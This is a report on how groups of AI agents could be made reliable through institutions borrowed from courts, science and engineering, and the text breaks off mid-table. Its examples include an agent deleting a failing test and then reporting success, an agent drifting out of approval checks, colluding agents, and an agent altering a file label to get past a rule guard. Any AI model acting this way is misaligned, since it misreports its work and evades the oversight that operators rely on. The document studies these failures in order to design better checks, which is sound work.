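# What AI collectives can learn from human institutions that correct errors

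## What does it mean for a group to correct its own errors?

A group corrects its own errors when some of its members find and undo the mistakes of others. Scientists referee papers and repeat experiments. Lawyers for opposite sides challenge each other's evidence, courts strike down government actions, and auditors check companies' books. Volunteers undo vandalism on Wikipedia and review one another's changes to open-source software. Members of these groups make mistakes, and some of them cheat, yet the groups get fairly reliable results. The usual explanation is that some members have the job of looking for other members' mistakes. Researchers have begun to ask whether groups of AI systems could become reliable in the same way.

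An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools as well as text. A model that uses a browser and a card number to book a train, working until the ticket arrives, is an agent, but the same model is not one when it only explains in a chat how to book. An *AI collective* is a population of AI agents that exchange messages, build on each other's work or share resources. Two coding agents that edit the same files form a collective even if they never exchange messages, because each works on what the other left behind.

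An agent's *base model* is the trained model it runs on, and many agents may be copies of the same one. An "author" agent and a "reviewer" agent can have different names and instructions but the same base model, in which case the reviewer may well miss what the author missed. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. A shop that lets an agent set its prices is the operator, even if another company trained the model.

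In this report, an *institution* is a lasting set of roles and rules that determine who may propose, check, make and reverse decisions. It doesn't need a building or staff. For example, a rule that nobody may approve their own change to the code is a small institution.

A *deviation* is a departure by one member from the standard that the collective is there to keep, in fact or in values. An agent that misreads a log and reports that all the tests passed has deviated in fact. An agent that deletes the failing test and then reports that all the tests passed has deviated in values, although its report is true. *Value drift* is a gradual change, after deployment, in what an agent aims at or treats as permitted. Picture a purchasing agent that asks a manager before every large order, then stops asking about suppliers it has used before, then stops asking. No single order looks like much of a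 breach. (Calling this an error assumes a fixed standard to measure it against, which is easier to come by for sums than for values.)

### Five steps, and two things to correct

Correction takes five steps. Someone notices the error, someone reports it, someone decides whether it is an error, someone repairs the damage, and someone changes the rule that allowed it.

In an invented example, a company clerk enters a supplier's invoice for 14,200 euros in the ledger as 142,000 in March. In April a colleague compares the ledger with the bank statement, sees that only 14,200 left the account, and tells the finance manager. To find out which record is wrong, he checks the invoice and calls the supplier, and he concludes that it's the ledger. The error has also inflated the company's costs for the quarter by 127,800 euros, and the company has already sent the quarterly figures to a lender, who now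 needs corrected ones. Finally, the manager makes a rule that a second person must confirm any entry above 10,000 euros.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. The colleague may notice the mismatch and say nothing because the clerk is a friend. The manager may trust the ledger over the bank. The company may fix its own books but forget to correct the lender's copy. And if the company completes the first four steps but skips the fifth, the same error can happen again next year.

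Institutions differ in who carries out each step of correcting an error. *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI* (Boer and Sileno, 2018) points out that a court usually acts only after a plaintiff believes something has gone wrong and brings the case, so the participants themselves have to notice the error. If the victim of a wrong never finds out about it, the quality of the judges makes no difference. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) starts from what it would take to make AI agents worse off for breaking rules, and names three capabilities: monitoring to detect a violation, adjudication to weigh the evidence, and enforcement to impose a penalty. These cover noticing and deciding, but not repairing the damage.

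An institution can correct an output or correct the member who produced it, and doing one does not do the other. If a clerk enters the wrong figure in a ledger, fixing the entry does not change the clerk. That's fine if he made a slip, but not if he inflated the figure on purpose. Firing him would still leave the wrong figure in the ledger.

An operator can correct an AI agent by rewriting its instructions, taking away its tools, suspending it or deleting it. Pierucci and colleagues sketch one scheme that moves an agent from active to warning to fined to suspended, with a way back from each penalty if the agent behaves. But if the fault is in the base model, a new agent running on the same model will have the same fault. Retraining that model could correct every agent that runs on it, which no employer can do with clerks.

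### The institutional thesis

The thesis examined here is that a collective can be more reliable than its members because of how it is arranged. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) proposes getting reliable collective behaviour from unreliable components by restricting what each agent can see. Krier, in *of swarms and sand gods*, compares the idea with RAID, a method of storing data across several cheap disks that is meant to be more reliable than using one expensive disk. The comparison works as long as the components don't all fail together. Copies of one base model might, so Krier wants a mix of models among the checkers.

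The "because" in the thesis matters, since a collective might do well simply because its members are good, or do badly in a way that a better model would fix without any new rules. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) sets out a test that compares what a collective gains from a change of structure with what it gains from added capability, and checks whether stronger reasoning can replace the structure. Any claim that an institution produced a result needs some comparison of this kind.

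*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) puts forward the broadest form of the thesis, which it calls "institutional alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Evans and his co-authors liken this to a parent correcting a child, and think it can't scale to billions of agents. Human societies, they argue, rely more on lasting templates such as courts, markets and bureaucracies than on individual virtue. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They propose that AI systems in one branch of government check those in other branches and in private companies. The essay reports no trial of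 any such institution.

Pierucci and colleagues offer a mechanism. Their starting worry is that agents which each pass their safety tests alone can still end up colluding once they interact, for instance by dividing a market between them. Training and instructions, on this account, give an agent norms with no "or else" attached. The proposed remedy is a public set of rules, outside the agents, with software that watches what they do and imposes penalties. In symbols, if $u_i(a)$ is what agent $i$ gets out of the combination of actions $a$, the institution changes it to

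$$u_i^I(a) = u_i(a) - S_i(a)$$

where $S_i(a)$ is the penalty for departing from the rule. Suppose the most that any agent can gain by breaking the rule, while the others keep it, is $\Delta u$. Set the penalty above $\Delta u$ and breaking the rule no longer pays.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that every violation is penalized. If the monitors catch one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain to deter an agent that weighs the expected penalty against the gain. Pierucci and colleagues also say that the scheme works whatever an agent's inner dispositions, but $u_i$ describes what the agent is after. A fine deters an agent only if losing the money interferes with something it pursues, so whoever sets the fine needs to know at least whether it does.

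A position paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious about penalties. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, concentrates on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it explicitly does not call for more punishment. The paper distinguishes a sanction from whatever makes it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. It also asks researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning the model together with the rules it works under, across different tasks, group compositions and methods of enforcement. The paper proposes experiments and should not be taken as evidence that the institutions work.

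*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives the fullest statement. It opens with the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart coordinated an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Törnberg then draws seven principles from political economy, organisation theory and the study of how groups come to know things, using a scientific community of agents as his running example.

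1. Reciprocal provision of collective goods: those who use a shared resource must contribute to it, for instance by reviewing papers in order to publish their own.
2. Accountable and contestable authority: editors and other judges record their reasons, keep their posts by performing well, and face independent appeals.
3. Functional differentiation: different members do jobs that call for different standards, such as producing work and evaluating it.
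4. Epistemic pluralism and independence: reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and they record their judgments before seeing anyone else's.
5. Institutionalized criticism and correction: replication and well-founded challenges earn rewards, and publication counts as a provisional judgment.
6. Human direction and delegated autonomy: people set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
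7. Institutional learning and adaptation: people compare rules by experiment and revise them when agents find ways around them.

Only one of the seven has "correction" in its name, but the accounts case would draw on several. The manager's ruling is an exercise of authority that somebody should be able to contest, and his new rule for large entries is institutional learning. Törnberg also distinguishes what a collective can do from whether it keeps to the purposes people set for it, which the word "reliable" tends to conflate. An institution could make a collective more capable while making it less faithful to those purposes.

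He says we can't assume that rules from human institutions will carry over to AI agents, and he doesn't claim that the principles work. He proposes to put matched populations of agents under different rules and compare the results. He has a stake in the answer because he runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles. Because agents can change identity or multiply, he would hold their operators accountable.

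The idea of building AI on institutional lines is older than language-model agents. Pierucci and colleagues trace two decades of work on "electronic institutions", software that governs how programs deal with one another. Designers used ISLANDER to specify roles and permitted exchanges, and its companion AMELI enforced them while the programs ran. When Boer and Sileno surveyed the field in 2018, they found valuable theory about organisations but could think of no practically valuable system that used the multi-agent approach to combine interesting sets of intelligent behaviours. Language models have changed what the member programs can do, but it is much less clear whether those changes suit the institutions.

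### Form without function

Human institutions developed around human abilities and motives, and much of what makes them work is not in their rules. A reviewer in a company remembers why the last attempt failed. She would be embarrassed to approve nonsense and might lose her job over it, and she trained somewhere different from the person she is reviewing. If a collective gives the title "reviewer" to an agent with none of this, the organisation chart looks the same and every stage still produces an approval. But the collective might be worse off than one with no reviewers, because people will trust the approvals.

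*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary software team made up of agents. A user sends in a vague request, and the product manager agent, with no memory of the project, turns it into a detailed specification for a feature nobody wanted. A human developer would remember past decisions and object, but the developer agent has no such memory and builds the feature flawlessly. The testing agent then tests it rigorously and passes it. The paper calls the result a "phantom bureaucracy". This thought experiment depends on the agents having no lasting memory, which operators can partly supply. But agents may lack other things that help people follow rules, such as moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation. Pierucci and colleagues concede that AI systems may have no reliable counterparts to these, so they rely on formal penalties alone.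 *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) adds employment, status, career and a tacit sense of responsibility to the list.

This counts against the courtroom example. A court carries on when one judge retires and another takes the seat, but the new judge is also a person, with legal training and a career to lose. Centuries of experience with courts have tested only the replacement of one human with another.

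Experiments so far don't settle the matter, partly because they mostly measure how well a team of agents does its task rather than how well it catches mistakes. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) calls fixed, pre-assigned roles an "anti-pattern" that imposes human limits on agents that don't have them, since an agent can switch freely from architect to analyst. Yet agents with almost complete freedom did worst in that study, with a quality score of 0.503 against 0.724 in a pilot where they worked in sequence within limits. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), hierarchies designed by people outperformed those designed by language models. Without a critic, the models tended to add unnecessary managers and layers. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026), which simulated a software company with eleven worker roles,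 found that stronger models spread the work across the roles while weaker ones concentrated it in a few. Whether an assigned role is used in practice therefore depends partly on the model filling it.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues that a system of language-model agents is "fundamentally different from a human organization", but that organisational ideas are still useful once adapted. Zhu turns this into a procedure. Before copying a mechanism, designers identify the failure it exists to prevent. If agents suffer from the same failure, designers rebuild the mechanism in a form that software can enforce. If agents don't, designers drop it, and if nobody knows, they treat it as a hypothesis. This seems right but hard to apply, because it's difficult to tell which parts of a successful institution make it work.

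*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how easy it is to misjudge whether a group corrects its own errors. An agent had to pass a restricted file to a specialist. It scored higher if it chose a specialist outside the organisation, but the rules forbade sending the file out without approval or, in some cases, an authorised clean-up of the file. The agent broke the rules in 0 of 384 runs with a detailed written instruction, and in 0 of 384 with a software guard that compared each move with the file's original permission. However, it never tried to break them under the instruction, while under the guard it tried in 51 runs and the guard stopped it every time. A different guard, which checked the file's current label, let 22 violations through, all in scenarios where the agent could alter the label first. The model DeepSeek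 V3.2 accounted for 18 of them.

The setting is narrow (only one model makes decisions in each run), and this is a first paper from a single research programme. Still, both guards held the same post and differed in the record they consulted. The instruction and the better guard had identical scores, but only the guard could be expected to keep working against a new member that ignores instructions. We can therefore learn little about an institution from a low error rate unless we also know what corrects the errors and whether it keeps working when the members change.

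## When does adding a checker reduce errors?

A *checker* is a member whose role is to accept or reject another member's work. It makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts work that is wrong, and a *false rejection* when it rejects work that is right. A checker can avoid every false rejection by accepting everything, or every false acceptance by rejecting everything, so either error rate is of little use without the other.

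The two rates also depend on which model does the checking and how it is instructed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested language models as checkers of proofs. The smaller open models accepted flawed proofs substantially more often than the leading ones, although their overall accuracy was at most about 10% lower. The wording of the instructions also affected accuracy, and one prompt cut GPT-5.2's by 27.3%.

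### One checker, then two

In an invented example, an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the good outputs. It therefore stops 80 wrong outputs and lets 20 through, and it blocks 45 good outputs and lets 855 through. Of the 875 outputs that pass, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%.

If the first checker and a second one of the same quality must both approve an output, and their mistakes are independent, the second catches 80% of the 20 remaining errors, leaving 4. It also rejects 5% of the 855 good outputs, leaving about 812. The share of approved outputs that are wrong falls to 4 in 816, or about 0.5%.

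But suppose the two checkers tend to miss the same errors, so that the second catches only 20% of what the first missed. Then 16 errors pass along with the same 812 good outputs, so about 1.9% of what passes is wrong. The second checker rejects as much good work as before but removes only a quarter as many errors.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs passed | Good outputs passed | Share of passed work that is wrong | Good outputs lost |
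|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |
| One checker | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 45 |
| Two independent checkers, both must approve | 4 | 812 | 0.5% | 88 |
| Two checkers with shared blind spots, both must approve | 16 | 812 | 1.9% | 88 |
| Two independent checkers, either may approve | 36 | 898 | 3.9% | 2 |

The first checker loses about half a good output for every error it removes. The independent second checker loses nearly three, and the one with shared blind spots loses more than ten. (An agent can redo rejected work, so "lost" may only mean delayed, though some work then goes round in circles.)

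In general, if a share $e$ of the work is wrong and a checker has false acceptance rate $a$ and false rejection rate $r$, the share of passed work that is wrong is

$$\frac{e\,a}{e\,a + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

This is lower than $e$ exactly when $a < 1 - r$, that is, when the checker approves wrong work less often than it approves good work. A second checker can fail this seemingly easy condition even if it has an excellent record when tested alone, because its rates must be measured on the work that reaches it, and the first checker has already removed the errors that are easy to see. In the example, a second checker that caught only 5% of the leftover errors would reject good and bad work at the same rate, so the share of wrong outputs would stay at 2.3%.

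Correlation makes this precise. Suppose both checkers catch a share $c$ of errors, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, with 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. The second checker then catches

$$c\,(1-\rho)$$

of what the first let through. Catching 20% instead of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.75.

The last row of the table comes from a different rule. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared the errors made under two arrangements of fallible decision-makers: a "hierarchy", in which a project needs approval at every level, and a "polyarchy", in which any one unit can approve it. A company payment that needs two signatures goes through a hierarchy. An author who can offer a manuscript to one publisher after another faces a polyarchy, since one acceptance is enough. Requiring every approval lowers false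 acceptances but raises false rejections, and requiring only one does the reverse.

The two rules differ only when the checkers disagree. In the example, independent checkers split on 32 of the wrong outputs and about 86 of the good ones. The strict rule blocks all of these, and the lenient rule passes them. So the strict rule is better if the harm from passing a wrong output is more than about 2.7 times the benefit of passing a good one. That is probably true for a payment to a stranger's bank account, but probably not for a list of ideas that someone will read anyway.

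The balance also changes as the agents improve. If the agent in the example erred in 1% of outputs instead of 10%, the first checker would stop 8 errors and block about 50 good outputs. A checker that was clearly worth having for a poor agent might not be worth having for a good one, unless the remaining errors are very serious.

### Separate authors, same failures

Independence looks extremely valuable from the arithmetic, and engineers have long tried to achieve it by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs the versions side by side and compares their answers. Each version checks the others, but if two versions give the same wrong answer, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

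In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from a single specification, and each version ran on one million test inputs. The versions were individually extremely reliable, so joint failures would have been very rare if the versions had failed independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the number of inputs on which more than one version failed was substantially higher than expected. The 1986 paper's conclusion, quoted on Ganssle's engineering blog, rejects independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the particular problem in the experiment.

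The programmers could make the same mistakes without copying from one another. They all read the same specification, and if one part of it is hard to get right, many of them will get that part wrong. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers published a reply. Even if the result doesn't hold for every program, it shows that programs written separately can still fail together.

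It is also hard to prove that failures are independent where this matters most, in software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for such software. Testers would have to observe joint failures, which are by design too rare to show up in testing.

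Cost used to limit these schemes, since $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a revival of interest now that language models write programs cheaply. Adding a tenth AI checker also costs very little, so an operator has good reason to ask whether it will catch anything the first nine missed.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

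The largest study of this question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 language models. The data came from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 multiple-choice questions). When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

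When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after controlling for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

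This measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. But Kim and colleagues also used models as checkers to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each checker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it passed a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers when its own were wrong.

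Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a problem in comparing models of different quality. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so simple agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

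Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. The paper also found that AI judges favour work by models similar to themselves.

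Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. The best recent measurement is in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Models judged which of two responses was better, and a choice counted as an error if it differed from a trusted label. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from the RewardBench dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

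A judge of this kind that is 92% accurate overall would, by the formula above, correct only about 40% of another's errors. In the worked example, with a correlation of 0.56, about 1.6% of the work that passes would be wrong, which is much closer to the bad case (1.9%) than to the good one (0.5%).

Using a second judge from another company made little difference. Across all the leading models in the study, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Among the weaker models, judges' errors were as correlated when their prompt styles differed as when they were the same.

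The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were right only about 66% of the time. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, a leading judge gets about 110 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. A small judge would object to 62 of these, but also to about 290 of the correct verdicts. When one of the best judges checks another, about half of its objections are justified, but it misses more of the errors. A weak but different checker is therefore most useful where its objections are easy to settle, for instance by running the code.

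Some of the errors that judges share may really be errors in the labels, because every judge that gets a mislabeled pair right is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten open-weight judges, but those judges erred on more than a third of pairs. For judges that err on 8%, even a few bad labels could account for a good part of the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the same difficulty. It found that language models and models built specifically to make judgments erred in mostly the same places, but its results could not show whether the cause was shared training, literal reading, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

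Another result seems to conflict with this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' work against lists of requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared an average of only 16.1% of their errors on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. In coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

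This is good evidence that the models are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they can catch each other's mistakes. A strict checker's mistakes are mostly false rejections, and a permissive checker's are mostly false acceptances. The same piece of work can't be both falsely rejected and falsely accepted, so the overlap would be low even if the permissive checker caught nothing that the strict one missed. The useful figure for judging whether a second checker would help is the overlap among false acceptances alone.

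*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring that. The experiment used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the 150 errors between them. One such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. Reviews by the same model also overlapped more in the errors they found (52%) than reviews by different models (37–46%).

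The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The comparison also counts only the errors found, although combining two reviews combines their false alarms too. The study has a single author and used a small set of documents. Still, it suggests that a different model can be worth adding even when its errors are far from independent. The better pair missed 43% of the errors, so many remained for a third reviewer to find.

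### Do extra checkers make each one slacker?

So far, we have assumed that adding a second checker doesn't change the first one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that extra guards could make the sites less secure. The passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* give three reasons.

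An added part can make the others fail, as when one aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the rest. People also make less effort when they think someone else will make up for it, which Sagan calls "social shirking". Finally, people who believe they have a backup take greater risks. Sagan says the managers who approved the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger relied on a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the cold weakened both.

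Unlike machine parts, reviewers are aware of each other, so they may shirk. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after reviews by more than 100 people, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. That's plausible, but the reviewers could equally have all missed the error for the same reason, such as trusting the same drawing.

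Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the effect of shirking depends on how much each additional guard weakens the others. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, the force peaks at 84% with two guards and is useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption and had each additional guard multiply every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed using mock attacks to find out.

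In the worked example, each of the two checkers would have to slacken from catching 80% of errors to catching about 55% before the pair let through as many errors as one careful checker did alone. If the two shared blind spots, a much smaller drop would have the same effect.

Some AI models perform worse in groups. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) simulated groups of up to five agents over 22,500 interactions and measured how well a model kept to its own judgment when the group backed a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 was severely vulnerable, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less so, and another model showed no "cognitive loafing" in any of fifteen conditions. The cause was expected consensus rather than the mere presence of other agents.

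These models gave up a right answer because others seemed to agree on a wrong one, which is not quite shirking in Sagan's sense, where a guard does less because others are on duty. The agents were also solving tasks rather than checking finished work. To test for shirking directly, researchers could give an AI checker the same documents twice, once with a note that four others will review them and once without, and compare the errors it finds.

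*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates failures that one part induces in another from failures with a common outside cause. The two need different remedies. If one AI checker follows another's verdict, the operator can withhold that verdict or not mention that there is another checker. This is harder to do with human guards who share a gatehouse. But if both AI checkers learned the same mistake in training, hiding them from each other won't correct it.

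Hiding the checkers from each other doesn't prevent overconfidence either, because the operator still knows how many there are. An operator who assumes the two checkers in the example are independent expects 4 wrong outputs to get through per 1,000 produced. With shared blind spots, 16 will get through, and more may if the operator trusts the second check and gives the agent harder work.

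## How does science find its mistakes, and how many does it miss?

Scientists check each other's work before and after publication. An author first writes up a result in enough detail for strangers to find fault with it, ideally with the data attached. In *peer review*, a journal editor then sends the paper to a few specialists, often unpaid and anonymous, who advise on whether to publish it. Once the paper is out, anyone can criticise it, rerun its analysis or *replicate* it by repeating the study with new data. If someone finds a mistake, the journal can print a correction (an *erratum*) or *retract* the paper, which tells readers not to rely on it.

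Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, lists four jobs that journals do: spreading results, certifying their quality, directing attention to some of them, and giving researchers career credit. He thinks journals do none of them well. Only certifying quality is error correction, but career credit gives people much of their motive to correct errors.

### Criticism and credit

The philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions for effective criticism in her 2002 book *The Fate of Knowledge*:

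- *Venues*: there are public places for criticism, such as journals that print replies as well as new research.
- *Uptake*: the community takes criticism seriously enough that its beliefs change over time in response.
- *Shared standards*: critics and authors accept some of the same standards, so a critic can show that a paper fails by a measure its author recognises.
- *Tempered equality of intellectual authority*: an argument gets a hearing whoever makes it, although the community can still take expertise into account.

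Venues for criticism are fairly easy to set up, but getting researchers to act on the criticism is harder. A journal can print a reply that seriously undermines a paper, and researchers may still go on citing the original.

These conditions don't explain why anyone would bother to criticise. Another philosopher, David Hull, argued in *Science as a Process* (1988) that scientists do it because they compete for credit, which they earn when others use their work. Their own work relies on other people's results, and a false one can ruin a project, so they check the results they need. They also have good reason to check a rival's result that contradicts their own. On this account, science can correct itself even if no scientist is disinterested. Hull also used it to explain why scientists treat fabrication as worse than stealing ideas, since a made-up result harms everyone who builds on it and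 not just one victim.

If Hull is right, a result that nobody needs may go unchecked indefinitely.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

In the best-known test of peer review, published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three reports of randomised trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that more than 400 reviewers examined each paper and found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors. In studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none, according to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*.

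Reviewers do no better at finding genuine errors than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the results of attempts to improve reviewing as mixed.

These figures may make peer review look worse than it is, because a reviewer who finds three of nine major errors has found enough to reject the paper. But most flawed papers probably have fewer than nine major errors. Suppose a paper has one, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting it. Three independent reviewers would all miss it about a third of the time, and reviewers who tend to overlook the same things would all miss it more often.

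### What happens when others repeat the work?

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published replications of 100 psychology studies. 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were on average about half as large as in the originals.

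A newer project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), covered the social and behavioural sciences more broadly. Tyner and colleagues published its replications in *Nature* in 2026. They retested 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and about 55% held up, again with effects roughly half the original size (summarised in Stewart-Williams, *Should We Trust Social Science Research*). *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science, so the problem is not limited to psychology.

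Some of the other 45% may be real effects that the original papers exaggerated. The replications had a greater than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but by a standard calculation, a study with a 99% chance of detecting an effect has only about a 57% chance of detecting one half as large. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the matter. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original.

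Rerunning a study's analysis on its own data often fails too, even though it should be easier than collecting new data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes rechecks of 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, because it was hard to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. In SCORE, other analysts worked on the original data but could make their own analytical choices, and 74% of these reanalyses reached the original conclusion, according to OKO.press' *Czy naukowcy się mylą*.

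WSJ Free Expression's *Social Science Has a Replication Problem* argues that replication projects like SCORE show science correcting itself, since research revealed that so much research doesn't replicate. That's fair, but SCORE was a dedicated seven-year project, and by 2026 the papers it retested were between eight and seventeen years old. Scientists can evidently find doubtful results when someone organises the search, but it's less clear that ordinary competition between scientists would have found these.

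### Retraction and the reward for output

Journals often take years to retract a paper. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), Steen, Casadevall and Fang put the average delay after publication at about 33 months. In the meantime, other papers can rely on the false result. Many authors also keep citing a paper after its retraction, apparently unaware of it. Hsiao and Schneider reported in 2021 that, of more than 13,000 passages in the biomedical literature that cited papers after their retraction, only about 5% mentioned the retraction. A retraction notice therefore meets Longino's condition that criticism have a venue, but does not guarantee uptake, which is another of her conditions.

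Most corrections are for smaller mistakes. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* looked at 127 articles on medical trials and found errata for 24 of them. These errata corrected 38 errors, 6 of which were major, such as an improvement reported as significant when it was not. Nobody knows how many errors remained in the other articles, so these figures don't show what share of mistakes journals correct.

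Better checking may not be enough if the rewards favour careless work. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) makes this argument with a simulation of competing laboratories. In the model, careful methods produce fewer false results but take more time, so careful labs publish less. New labs are more likely to copy the methods of labs that publish more. Over many generations, effort falls and the share of false results rises, even though nobody cheats or intends to do worse work. Replication slows this decline in the simulation but does not stop it.

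The argument seems to apply to AI agents at least as well. A new human lab copies its parent's methods imperfectly over several years, but an operator can copy the agent with the most accepted papers in minutes. Which methods spread will then depend heavily on the reviewers' preferences. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites audits in which language-model reviewers overrated papers written by language models, marked down statements that disclosed risks, and rewarded confident overclaiming. Agents that competed for such reviewers' approval would probably learn to overclaim.

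### Can AI reviewers find planted errors?

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They used AI models to insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four kinds: mathematical, numerical, in citations, and general, such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. Twelve AI reviewers then examined the papers, and a panel of three other models judged which errors each had found.

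Some reviewers were single models given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and others were the same models given detailed instructions. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and look up papers. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines several models with compulsory checks.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
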